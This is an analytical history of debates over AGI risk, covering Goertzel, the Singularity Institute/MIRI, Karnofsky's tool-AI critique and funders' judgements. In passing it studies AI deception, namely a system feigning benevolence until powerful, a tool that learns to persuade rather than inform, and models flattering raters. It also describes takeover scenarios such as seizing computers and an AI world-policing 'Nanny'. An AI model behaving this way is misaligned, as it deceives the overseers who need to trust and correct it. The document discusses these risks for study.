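Goertzel also doubted that anyone could make a provably safe AGI. A proof about the real world depends on assumptions, and he asked whether most scientists or the institute itself would decide if they were reasonable. A proof that relied on current physics might become worthless when physicists next revised their theories. A proof also covers only the possibilities its authors have allowed for, and Goertzel joked that none could rule out aliens who were waiting for humanity to reach an IQ of 333 before coming to eat it. He thought nobody knew how to turn "safety" into a goal precise enough to prove anything about, and he called Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition a great science-fiction idea but "incredibly infeasible". He also suspected that any highly intelligent system running on a realistic amount of hardware would be partly unpredictable.

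Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped for strong guarantees that an AI would keep trying to be Friendly as it rewrote itself, but they did not aim to prove that everything would turn out well. They hoped for this because a computer chip does almost exactly what its program specifies. They distinguished between what an agent tries to achieve and what it achieves. For example, nobody could tell by inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whether it would beat Garry Kasparov, but an inspection might show that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones.

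This answers the objection about aliens and much of the one about physics, but it does not explain how to define Friendliness or address Goertzel's suspicion that practical minds are unpredictable. They also set a very demanding standard, writing that an AI might have to make a million changes to its code without a catastrophe. For a 99 per cent chance of success, the risk from each independent change could be no more than about one in 100 million. Testing could hardly establish a risk that low, which is a good reason to want a proof but does not show that one is possible.

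Goertzel claimed that his GOLEM design (Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture) was closer to provable Friendliness than anything the institute had made public. In *GOLEM*, Goertzel (2014) described it as a "meta-architecture", a structure that fits around another AGI system. The whole system is meant to become radically more intelligent while preserving its original goals. A powerful narrow AI estimates probabilities for it, presumably including the probability that a proposed new version would achieve those goals. If so, GOLEM resembles Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but uses estimates instead of proofs.

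The argument for GOLEM was informal, so it did not prove the design safe, and errors in the probability estimates could let a bad version through. Goertzel said that GOLEM needed far too much computing power to be practical. He used it to support his doubts, since the only route he saw to provable safety required a machine that nobody could build.

Goertzel has not changed his mind about proofs. In May 2024 he published a post calling provably safe AGI "potentially a very dangerous concept". But he has continued to work on stable goals. That December, in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) looked for ways to let an AGI rewrite itself while keeping certain essential things about it the same.

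### Experiments first

Because Goertzel did not believe in proofs, he proposed learning from experiments. Researchers would build early AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers, video-game characters, robot maids and assistants for scientists. They would study how these systems thought and how ethically they behaved, then use the results to work out a theory. Humanity might then decide to build a superhuman AI capable of a hard takeoff, pause AGI development because of the risks, or build an "AGI Nanny" to keep dangerous technologies under control.

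Unlike Goertzel's 2002 proposal for experiments on chimp-level AIs, this plan at least included a pause as a possible outcome. Its main weakness, which it shared with the ethics tests the institute had planned for AGISim, is that weak systems may reveal little about strong ones. Goertzel admitted that he didn't know how likely an apparently friendly AGI was to stay friendly through a hard takeoff, and he expected early experiments to help answer this. But Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it became powerful, because people would destroy it if they knew its real goals. For example, a robot toddler that shares its toys may care about the other children, or it may only have learned that sharing pleases the teacher, and its behaviour will be the same in both cases for as long as the teacher is in charge.

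Goertzel's experiments might still have shown how a system's goals changed as it learned. Bad results would have been a clear reason to stop, but good results would have been harder to interpret. An engineer can use the laws of physics to predict from a model how a full-sized bridge will behave, but nobody had laws like that for minds.

The pause was also less of a safeguard than it seems. Goertzel wrote in the essay that humanity would not voluntarily halt technological progress, whatever he or anyone else did. Fifteen months later, Goertzel and Pitt argued that governments were very unlikely to ban AGI research. They thought nobody could write a rule that separated early AGI from useful narrow software until an "AGI Sputnik" moment, an achievement that made human-level AGI look close, and that by then countries would gain too much by ignoring a ban. An agreement to pause would face the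 same difficulties. Goertzel could still have stopped his own work, but the essay did not say what findings would lead him to do so.

### Whether Bostrom and Hanson agreed with him

Goertzel wrote that most knowledgeable futurists who had come into close contact with the institute's ideas did not accept the Scary Idea, and he named Hanson, Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil. He was right about Hanson, who replied to the essay that he was sceptical that one unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month. Even if it could, Hanson saw only a remote chance that its creators would control it with a provably friendly design. He mainly doubted that a single machine would get so far ahead, whereas Goertzel thought that one that did might well turn out to be kind.

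Bostrom is a more doubtful case. When a reader on LessWrong asked for a reference to his views, someone offered a 2003 paper in which he urged caution about AI without friendly goals. The paper did not settle the question, because Goertzel urged caution too. In 2010 Bostrom may have thought the risk lower than the institute's staff did. But he published a defence of two of the claims they relied on in 2012, and his book *Superintelligence* in 2014. By October 2025 Goertzel counted him among Yudkowsky's intellectual allies. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel wrote that Yudkowsky had aired every idea in Bostrom's book earlier and more thoroughly.

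### The 2012 dialogue

Luke Muehlhauser, who had joined the institute in September 2011 and soon became its executive director, discussed the essay with Goertzel in an exchange that began in January 2012. According to *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Michael Anissimov of the institute had by then promised Goertzel a rigorous argument for the Scary Idea but had not produced one. Goertzel asked the institute to publicly withdraw the idea, argue for it properly, or admit that it was an intuition. He would accept a careful philosophical paper, like the one David Chalmers had written about the Singularity, and did not insist on mathematics.

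Muehlhauser largely agreed with this complaint. He said the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute, but nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it to his satisfaction. He planned to work through the arguments and write up those for whatever he still believed. His agreement was a considerable concession, because some supporters of the institute had been telling Goertzel that the institute had proved OpenCog would kill everyone.

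Goertzel committed to stopping his work and doing something else if somebody gave him a rational argument that it would most probably be destructive to humanity. He had never given such a clear condition before. But "most probably" is a high standard, and an argument that his work had a 20 per cent chance of killing everybody would not meet it. He would also be the judge of the argument, and he described himself as "a fairly stubborn maverick kind of guy".

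#### Stupid goals

Goertzel and Muehlhauser also disagreed about whether a very intelligent machine could have a very stupid goal. Goertzel's example was reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser expected such a machine to keep this goal, for the reasons in Omohundro's paper on AI drives. Goertzel doubted that the machine was possible. He argued that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computing, so a real mind would have to do much of its work through processes that no goal fully controlled. Its goals would then tend to drift, and he had a strong intuition that they would drift away from goals like the Mickey Mouse one.

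In 2002 Goertzel had worried that much the same drift would carry an AI away from Friendliness, but by 2010 he hoped it would carry one away from stupidity. Both could be true if drift tends to lead towards better goals, but he admitted he had no rigorous argument that it does.

Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) returned to the subject in the spring in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, where they argued over Bostrom's thesis that intelligence and final goals can in principle vary independently. Goertzel said that what is possible in principle hardly matters, and proposed an "Interdependency Thesis" that a system's intelligence strongly affects which goals it is likely to have in practice. He thought a superintelligence whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would probably end up with a less idiotic one. A reader replied that people already devote much of their lives to pi,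 inventing algorithms and building supercomputers for it. That is true, but those people presumably care about other things too.

Goertzel was right that forecasters need to say what is likely as well as what is possible. But a connection between intelligence and goals supports his case only if it favours goals that are good for people. A superintelligence might give up calculating pi for a far grander project that also has no place for human beings.

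Goertzel's argument against Omohundro's AI drives was weaker. He thought the drives would apply only if many separate AIs competed for resources, as animals do. Muehlhauser replied that the drives come from planning. Omohundro's example of a chess robot supports this reply, because the robot has no other AIs to compete with.

### *Nine Ways* and the case for open development

Goertzel and Pitt published their alternative to provable safety in February 2012. Their nine recommendations were:

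1. Design the AGI so that it can acquire every kind of ethical knowledge that people have, including habits, memories of past cases and rational principles.
2. Teach it ethics through plenty of interaction, in a way that suits its stage of development.
3. Give it a stable system of goals in which a few top goals govern the rest.
4. Keep the early stages of recursive self-improvement fairly slow, with people closely involved.
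5. Connect it closely to the "global brain" of people and computers on the Internet.
6. Help people with very different views to reach a deep consensus about values, which could then guide the AGI.
7. Create a community of AGIs that support one another.
8. Develop AGI software and the theory of AGI ethics together, at a measured pace.
9. Develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later.

Several of these are aims more than methods, and Goertzel and Pitt said that none of the nine was well understood. For example, they thought a community of AGIs could correct a member that began to behave badly, but might be helpless if that member went through a hard takeoff. Their own project, OpenCog, had made little progress on the list. Its characters in virtual worlds had goals such as keeping up their energy, reducing uncertainty and seeking company. Goertzel and Pitt wrote that they had not chosen the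 social goals specifically to promote Friendliness, because they were still trying to understand how such goals affected behaviour.

They preferred to develop AGI in the open, partly because they distrusted any small group that claimed to know what was best for everyone. With public code, more people can find bugs, and outside theorists can point to specific flaws in the design. Secrecy might not keep an AGI out of the wrong hands, since outsiders can take it by force, leaders can become corrupt and members can defect. They acknowledged that terrorists could copy an open project, but argued that much dangerous knowledge was already public and terrorists rarely used it, apparently because the people who join such groups seldom have the skill to turn it into working technology.

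They presented this as an intuition and said nobody could weigh the two risks rigorously. The point about terrorists is reassuring only while building an AGI remains difficult. Once the code works, a malicious group may need little more than a copy of it and enough computers.

Their more unusual argument for hurrying was that computers and programming tools keep getting better, so the same AGI ideas would lead to faster progress in ten years' time than in 2012. If people started early, they argued, development would be slow enough for ethical theory to keep up. This works if early research uses up ideas that would otherwise arrive all at once on much faster machines. But the early code would remain available, especially in an open-source project, and anyone could later run it on the faster machines with ten years of improvements already made. Starting sooner might then bring the dangerous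 period forward.

The paper also described the AGI Nanny, an AGI of at least human intelligence with wide powers to watch and police the world but no inclination to radically modify itself. It would prevent anyone from creating a highly advanced AGI too early, and give up its power once people understood enough to go ahead safely. Muehlhauser and Salamon had written in another paper that building a Nanny would probably require solving the problem of stable goals. Goertzel replied that a machine that did not rewrite itself would not need that solution. His reply is plausible if the Nanny would not modify itself, although Omohundro had argued that a capable machine would want to improve itself. Goertzel and Pitt could not say how a Nanny would come to power ethically.

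### Burden of proof and the cost of delay

At the end of the dialogue, Goertzel said that both sides were relying on intuition. In his view, the institute's people strongly felt that AGI would kill everyone, but their arguments showed only that it plausibly might. He likewise felt strongly that OpenCog would turn out benevolent if people raised it well, but he could fully defend only the claim that it might. He added that in a modern democracy a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while stopping someone else's takes either an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria.

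This fairly describes how societies usually treat new projects, but it is less convincing as a rule for a project that could kill people who never agreed to it. Governments generally require a company to show that a new drug is reasonably safe before selling it, rather than requiring critics to prove that it is deadly. In a similar dispute about goals, a commenter on Part 2 of the dialogue thought the institute did not need to defend Bostrom's thesis, because the burden of proof was on those who claimed that great intelligence reveals something about a machine's goals.

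A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the burden of proof. Suppose an AGI like OpenCog has a 50 per cent chance of going through a hard takeoff, and such a takeoff has a 50 per cent chance of ending in extinction. The risk of extinction by this route is then 25 per cent. Goertzel would be right that extinction was not "highly likely", and his condition for stopping would not be met. He could therefore be right to reject the Scary Idea and still have a strong reason to stop, since few people would let a company open a factory that had a one in four chance of killing everyone on Earth.

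Goertzel thought that stopping AGI development would also be deadly. People die every day of diseases that an advanced AGI might cure, and he suggested, not entirely seriously, that anyone who held back a beneficial AGI over speculative concerns was killing his grandmother. About 55 million people died in 2010, when the world population was nearly 7 billion. If an AGI would have prevented all those deaths, a year's delay would let about 0.8 per cent of the people alive die. Counting only those people, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points.

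That threshold is low for anyone who puts the risk at 25 per cent, as long as somebody uses the year to make AGI safer, but high for anyone who thinks, as Goertzel did, that safety research achieves little without a working system to study. It is also much lower if future generations count. Bostrom had argued in 2003 that, for a utilitarian, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Goertzel thought delay carried a risk of extinction too, because people were developing other dangerous technologies and might need an AGI's help to survive them.

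### Goertzel's position since 2025

In his October 2025 reply to a new book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Goertzel wrote that his conclusion was largely unchanged since 2010. He accepted that nobody could rule out AGI causing human extinction, but saw no good reason to think it likely. He expected human-level AGI around 2029, though not from larger language models alone. He was more worried about mass unemployment during the transition, and about frightened governments leaving AGI to a small elite or driving it underground. He told Shapira that a superintelligence might well converge on compassionate values even if it started out nasty, though he had not quite managed to convince himself of this. In *Goals That Grow Back*, he wrote that the effect of self-modification on an AI's values had received little serious study. He leads SingularityNET, which develops decentralised AI platforms, as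 well as the OpenCog Foundation and the society that runs the AGI conferences. His teams at SingularityNET and the company TrueAGI are building Hyperon, an AGI system he hopes will be capable of reflection and moral judgement. Hyperon's first product that ordinary people can easily talk to is OmegaClaw, an AI agent he described in *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*.

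## How donors assessed the Singularity Institute, and what it became

Goertzel wanted the institute to justify its argument. Prospective donors also had to judge whether its staff could do anything about the danger. GiveWell, which had mostly studied charities working on international aid, looked into this because its readers kept asking. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run GiveWell, did most of the work over about two years.

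### A tiny chance of an enormous benefit

Karnofsky wrote in GiveWell's short blog post *Singularity Summit* (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he did not think the institute was a good place to donate. A reader, Paul Crowley, asked in the comments how any charity helping people alive today could compete with one that made extinction even slightly less likely.

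Karnofsky said he would pay to avert even a one in a billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure, but he objected to the reasoning in Pascal's Mugging. In this thought experiment, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an unimaginably large reward in return. You can't be certain he is lying, and if the reward is big enough, even a minuscule chance of it seems to be worth more than the wallet. Handing it over would still be foolish. Karnofsky felt the same about donating to the institute, because he could not confidently put its chance of success above any threshold, however low.

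Nick Beckstead, another reader, compared giving to voting. A voter in an American swing state may have about a one in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and few people call voting a Pascal's mugging. If a donor has the same chance of reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point, the gift reduces the risk by one in a billion on average, which saves an average of seven lives in a world of seven billion people. This is a good reason not to dismiss small probabilities, but Beckstead had no evidence that a donation would do even that much and said only that he found it plausible.

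Karnofsky was also bothered that the case for such charities seemed to depend so little on facts, since it would sound equally good whatever the charity proposed to do and whoever worked there. The institute's staff told GiveWell in February 2011 that they too rejected the mugging argument, although others might use it on their behalf. But Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the supporters he met had relied mainly on the claim that even an infinitesimal chance of success was enough.

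### What the staff could show in 2011

At the February interview, the staff said they had no immediate plans for spending more money. They were still laying the groundwork for a Friendly AI project, which might eventually cost several million dollars a year. The institute had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Peter Thiel.

Karnofsky could not judge the research himself, so he asked for achievements that an outsider could recognise, such as patents, publications or commercial products. The staff answered that they had often changed direction. Yudkowsky's programming language, Flare, might have impressed people, but he had decided it was the wrong problem to solve. The staff were now trying to publish in academic journals. Michael Vassar, the president, was also planning a panel of well-known experts to interpret research on subjects such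 as nutrition, partly to show that the institute's people were good at such work.

The staff were wary of commercial products, because knowledge that helped people build AGI in general could work against their mission. Karnofsky thought they could avoid this risk by choosing harmless areas such as speech recognition and translation. The staff's caution looks better now than it did then, because in 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in a paper on machine translation.

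### The "Google Maps AGI"

The staff had named Jaan Tallinn as one of their most impressive supporters, and Karnofsky thought that Tallinn might change his mind. The two spoke by phone in May 2011, joined by Dario Amodei, and then exchanged emails for six weeks. Tallinn compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei doubted that anyone understood the situation well enough for that comparison, and suggested that the actions people associated with defusing the bomb might be the most likely to set it off.

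Most of the emails were about a program that Karnofsky imagined working like Google Maps. It would first work out what its user wanted. Then it would predict the outcome of each possible action from a fixed set of data and score each outcome by the user's wishes. It would display the best plan, with tools for examining the consequences, but would not carry it out. Karnofsky thought most existing software already worked like this, so he expected the first AGI to do so as well.

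Tallinn accepted that someone could build such a system, but he thought it would be unstable because anybody could connect it to a simple "master" program that kept asking for plans and carrying them out. His example was a master program that repeatedly asked which data to send over the Internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. He also worried that, during the prediction step, a system faced with a very hard question might seize more computers to answer it. Karnofsky replied that prediction was only a calculation and gave the program no means of seizing anything.

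At the end, Tallinn summarised Karnofsky's view as a claim that three things were almost certain: the first AGI would be of this kind, it would have no harmful side effects, and nobody would use it to build a more dangerous one. Tallinn gave all three together a probability of less than 10 per cent, because the claim contained too many "ANDs". If each part has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, all three hold only about half the time. For all three to be 99 per cent likely, each has to be about 99.7 per cent likely given the ones before it.

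Karnofsky said this was close to his view but not exactly the same. He thought specialised AI programs would probably make the institute's work obsolete before anyone built an AGI. A program that was superhuman only at philosophy, for example, could quickly redo everything the institute had done.

He also thought no reasonable person would be tempted to connect Google Maps to a car and let it drive, although Google had announced its self-driving car project the previous autumn.

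### A proof that might be wrong

Karnofsky (2012) published his conclusions on LessWrong in May. GiveWell would not recommend the institute, and he thought withholding money would probably help its mission more than donating would.

Karnofsky's first objection was that an AI the institute believed to be Friendly would be extremely dangerous. He imagined that the institute had built a superintelligence with a seemingly airtight argument for its Friendliness, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent people with relevant experience had checked the argument. Even then, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. He quoted Wei Dai's point that cryptographers often prove a system secure and later find a mistake in the proof or in their definition of security. He added that the programmers might describe their values perfectly and discover too late that those values were catastrophic. The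 AI might also have a faulty picture of the world, which would become apparent only after it had changed the world a great deal.

He admitted that he had no tight argument for the 90 per cent figure. But he was drawing on the institute's own belief that a small error could kill everyone, so the institute could not easily call him too pessimistic. He wrote that complex plans usually fail when people cannot test and correct them along the way.

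Muehlhauser replied that this objection depended on the next one, about tools. He argued that a Friendly AI with a 90 per cent chance of failing would be a terrible bet if there were a safer way to build AGI, but perhaps the best available if everyone else's AGI was practically certain to fail. This argument rests on the assumption that somebody will switch on an AGI whatever the institute does. Karnofsky was not persuaded, and Muehlhauser later said they were talking past each other.

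In a 2013 conversation that MIRI published, Yudkowsky gave a different reason for relying on theory rather than tests. He would trust a thousand successful trials to predict the next one under the same conditions, but not to predict how an AI would behave once it became superintelligent. This argument against relying on tests doesn't give a reason to trust an untested theory.

### Tools and agents

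Karnofsky's second objection developed the idea from his emails. Both a "tool" and an "agent" calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but an agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows its calculation to a person. He argued that a tool has no motive to deceive anyone, because its instructions don't tell it to maximise anything in the world. People could therefore, he said, use a tool-AGI to study Friendliness and to test possible goals safely before giving them to an agent.

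He complained that the institute assumed an AGI would be an agent. Supporters often referred him to Omohundro's paper on AI drives. But that paper defined an AI as a system that has goals and acts to achieve them, so it could not show that an AGI had to be an agent.

Others had told Karnofsky that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that a programmer reckless enough to do so would not slow down for a theory of Friendliness, and that it would make more sense to stop such people with security measures. This was a strong objection to an institute that hoped other builders would use its theory, and Yudkowsky had admitted something similar about the 2001 Guidelines.

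In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky denied believing that every sufficiently advanced tool is really an agent, and he allowed that a tool might be somewhat safer. But he thought that calling a program a tool did not make the mathematics much easier to get right. He wrote that a tool-AGI designed by Marcus Hutter would kill him just as AIXI would. Later that year he wrote a separate essay, *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, about systems that make plans without modifying themselves.

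A tool could be dangerous if its user could not understand the plans it produced. Most people can tell whether a Google Maps route goes to the right town, but nobody could check a thousand-page plan for ending a disease as easily, so the program would have to summarise it. If the programmers had trained it to produce summaries that users approved of, it might learn to persuade people rather than inform them. One commenter thought that someone following such a plan could take over the world without knowing it.

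Another commenter, a systems administrator, said he automated his work by first writing a program that answered a question. Once it did so reliably, he let it act with as little human input as possible. He made many errors before he learned to do this safely, and the results still surprised him.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it answered questions and left users to act on the answers, much as Karnofsky had expected. Within a few years, companies had connected such language models to web browsers and other software and were selling them as agents. Karnofsky was right that people could build a very capable tool before they built an agent, but he had expected them to be much more cautious about letting it act.

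Muehlhauser conceded that the institute had not written a clear answer to the argument about tools. He also said that studying tools was part of a Friendly AI researcher's job, and that a self-improving agent based on Coherent Extrapolated Volition was only one possible approach. He understood why people had thought such an agent was the institute's whole plan.

### An unlikely scenario

Karnofsky's last objection to the theory was that the institute's scenario depended on too many assumptions. He argued that Friendliness theory would matter only if AGI arrived in a sudden jump, before specialised programs had transformed the world or people's understanding of AI. He thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that the distinction between Friendly and unFriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant, unimportant or nonsensical.

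He also doubted that programmers would build the intelligence first and add the goals separately. As far as he could tell, the only way to measure the intelligence of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, was to see whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give. He thought a successful AGI project might build in much of what people want without a special theory. This was a perceptive guess, since companies later trained language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. But a model can earn high ratings by flattering its users, and Yudkowsky had described this kind of gap between approval and real benefit in 2001.

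Muehlhauser responded partly by describing the institute's mission more broadly. He pointed to the Singularity Summit and to Yudkowsky's essays on rationality and Harry Potter fan fiction, the last of which had attracted mathematicians and programmers. Karnofsky answered that a broader mission made the institute harder to defend, because it then had to show impressive results in more kinds of work.

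### The organisation's record

Karnofsky thought the institute's record was poor for a group that hoped to solve Friendliness before anyone else built an AGI. Its staff published little, spent much of their time on LessWrong posts and rationality training, and had no clear goals that outsiders could hold them to. He also worried about the 2009 theft, which came to about 22 per cent of that year's $541,080 budget, and about the lack of a satisfactory public explanation.

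He especially doubted that the institute's people were unusually rational. He had read and enjoyed most of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, but he did not think that writing enjoyable essays on the subject showed that their author was rational. He thought the best evidence of rationality was impressive success at something difficult. He also suspected that overconfidence led supporters to blame disagreement on other people's poor reasoning instead of improving their own arguments.

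Muehlhauser, who saw a draft, said he generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or mistaken but not yet answered in clear writing. In the comments he was harsher than Karnofsky, writing that a donor database, a strategic plan, proper bookkeeping and basic management all came "literally from the *Nonprofits for Dummies* book". When he became executive director and phoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He denied that lack of money was to blame, since many of the improvements cost less than other things the institute had paid for, such as Goertzel's AGI research.

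Yudkowsky replied that he had known he could not run the organisation. He had hoped others could run it while he worked on Friendly AI and wrote his essays, but they had not succeeded either.

One commenter suggested that if the institute had ignored basic books on management, its disagreements with mainstream AI researchers might also have come from ignoring basics. Another said that small charities often take years to become professional, and that he had watched this happen at the Wikimedia Foundation. He was probably right about charities in general. But the institute was asking people to trust its judgement on a subject where they could not check it, so its failures in areas they could check were bound to count against it.

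### Muehlhauser's changes and the new name

Some of the repairs had begun before Muehlhauser arrived. Amy Willey Labenz, the former intern who had discovered the theft, consolidated the bank accounts and arranged for three or four people to check them regularly. Muehlhauser came as an intern in April 2011 and became executive director that November, according to Timelines. The institute then published a strategic plan and regular progress reports, which Karnofsky welcomed.

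The institute also gave up activities that other groups could carry on. In 2012 its rationality training became a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. That December, Singularity University, an unrelated company with a similar name, announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit. On 30 January 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

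MIRI's new mission was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence had a positive impact. It planned to do research, raise public awareness and give advice, and to build such an intelligence itself only "as necessary". In April Muehlhauser announced that MIRI would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. Researchers met for week-long workshops on logic and probability, where they worked on questions such as how a system can reason about its own reasoning.

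Muehlhauser explained the change to Karnofsky, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt that October. He thought nobody else would do the technical work. He also expected it to attract more capable people than strategy research had, and to get more attention from academics. Yudkowsky said civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so MIRI should "just go do it".

Their visitors had doubts. Steinhardt was not sure that mathematicians had the right skills. Amodei asked why an AI would be unsafe if it used a vision system that Google might build from neural networks, whose inner workings nobody fully understood. Yudkowsky said he would be fairly comfortable with such a component if it only recognised things. He worried more about components that chose actions, and most about any that could change the AI's own code, because one mistake there could permanently alter its goals.

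Muehlhauser admitted that the fastest route to AGI was probably a "massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". MIRI was therefore developing a theory for carefully designed systems while expecting that somebody else might build a messy one first. If Yudkowsky was right that nobody could add safety to a finished system, MIRI's results would be of little use to that developer.

### How later funders judged the research

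The largest assessments of this work came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell and was led by Karnofsky. In August 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000 "despite our strong reservations about the technical research we reviewed". Muehlhauser had left MIRI the year before to work at Open Philanthropy, so the funder was not a complete outsider.

In September 2016 MIRI released "Logical Induction", a paper on how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. A machine learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy considered outstanding reviewed it very favourably. Open Philanthropy cited the review as one reason for its next grant to MIRI, $3.75 million over three years, in October 2017. By then it had also made more grants to others in the field, so a large grant to MIRI would look less like an endorsement of MIRI's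 approach. Daniel Dewey, who managed Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, had written that July that he found other approaches more promising than MIRI's.

Two more two-year grants followed, of $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. The second provided about seven times the institute's 2009 budget each year. The institute's standing had recovered greatly since Karnofsky's verdict, and a favourable expert review was the sort of evidence he had asked for in 2011. But the funders were partly supporting a neglected field, which makes the grants weaker evidence of the quality of the research itself.

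In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default, which left outsiders with less to assess. Its annual fundraiser raised $2.5 million in 2017, about $950,000 in 2018 and $600,000 in 2019. MIRI thought the secrecy might have contributed to the decline, because donors could not easily evaluate private research, but it also listed lower cryptocurrency prices and changes in tax law as possible causes. In December 2020 it reported that the research it had begun in 2017 was progressing slowly and that it needed to change course.

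### From building an AGI to stopping everyone

Yudkowsky had by then become much more pessimistic. In June 2022 he published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect an AGI to kill everyone. In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, announced that MIRI would now put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. He wrote that research on making AI safe was very unlikely to advance quickly enough. MIRI wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser as director in 2015, made this case to the general public in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025.

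The organisation had gone from planning to build the first superhuman AI to asking governments to stop everyone from building one. It had always believed that a careless project could cause human extinction, but it no longer expected anyone, including itself, to solve the technical problem in time.

Its view of government had also changed. In 2001, Yudkowsky had opposed regulation, arguing that nobody could inspect an AI for Friendliness and that uncooperative countries would carry on anyway. The inspection objection does not apply to a halt, because inspectors would only have to look for large collections of computer chips. But the argument about uncooperative countries applies to a halt at least as much as to a safety law.

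Critics say that MIRI helped create the companies it now wants to stop. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had a motive to say this about a prominent critic, but the claim about DeepMind is well supported. Its founders met Thiel through Yudkowsky, though they might have found another investor without him.

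Yudkowsky has publicly described OpenAI's launch as a disaster for humanity's chances of survival. Tallinn partly defended the institute's advocacy in his emails to Karnofsky. He found that developers of specialised AI were usually unaware of the danger, and that those who knew of it had often learned about it through the institute's work. Without that work, the same companies might have started later but with less concern for safety.

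The institute tried to avoid helping AGI builders, and in 2011 its staff were reluctant to develop commercial products for this reason. But it took much less care with its public message, which was that machines could surpass people and become enormously powerful. An investor who believed this, but did not believe that the machines would probably kill everyone, had a good reason to fund an AGI company. Karnofsky suspected in 2012 that Thiel did not share the institute's views on Friendliness. He had never seen Thiel endorse them publicly, and Thiel seemed to him, from his talks at the Summits, to want innovation in general to go faster.
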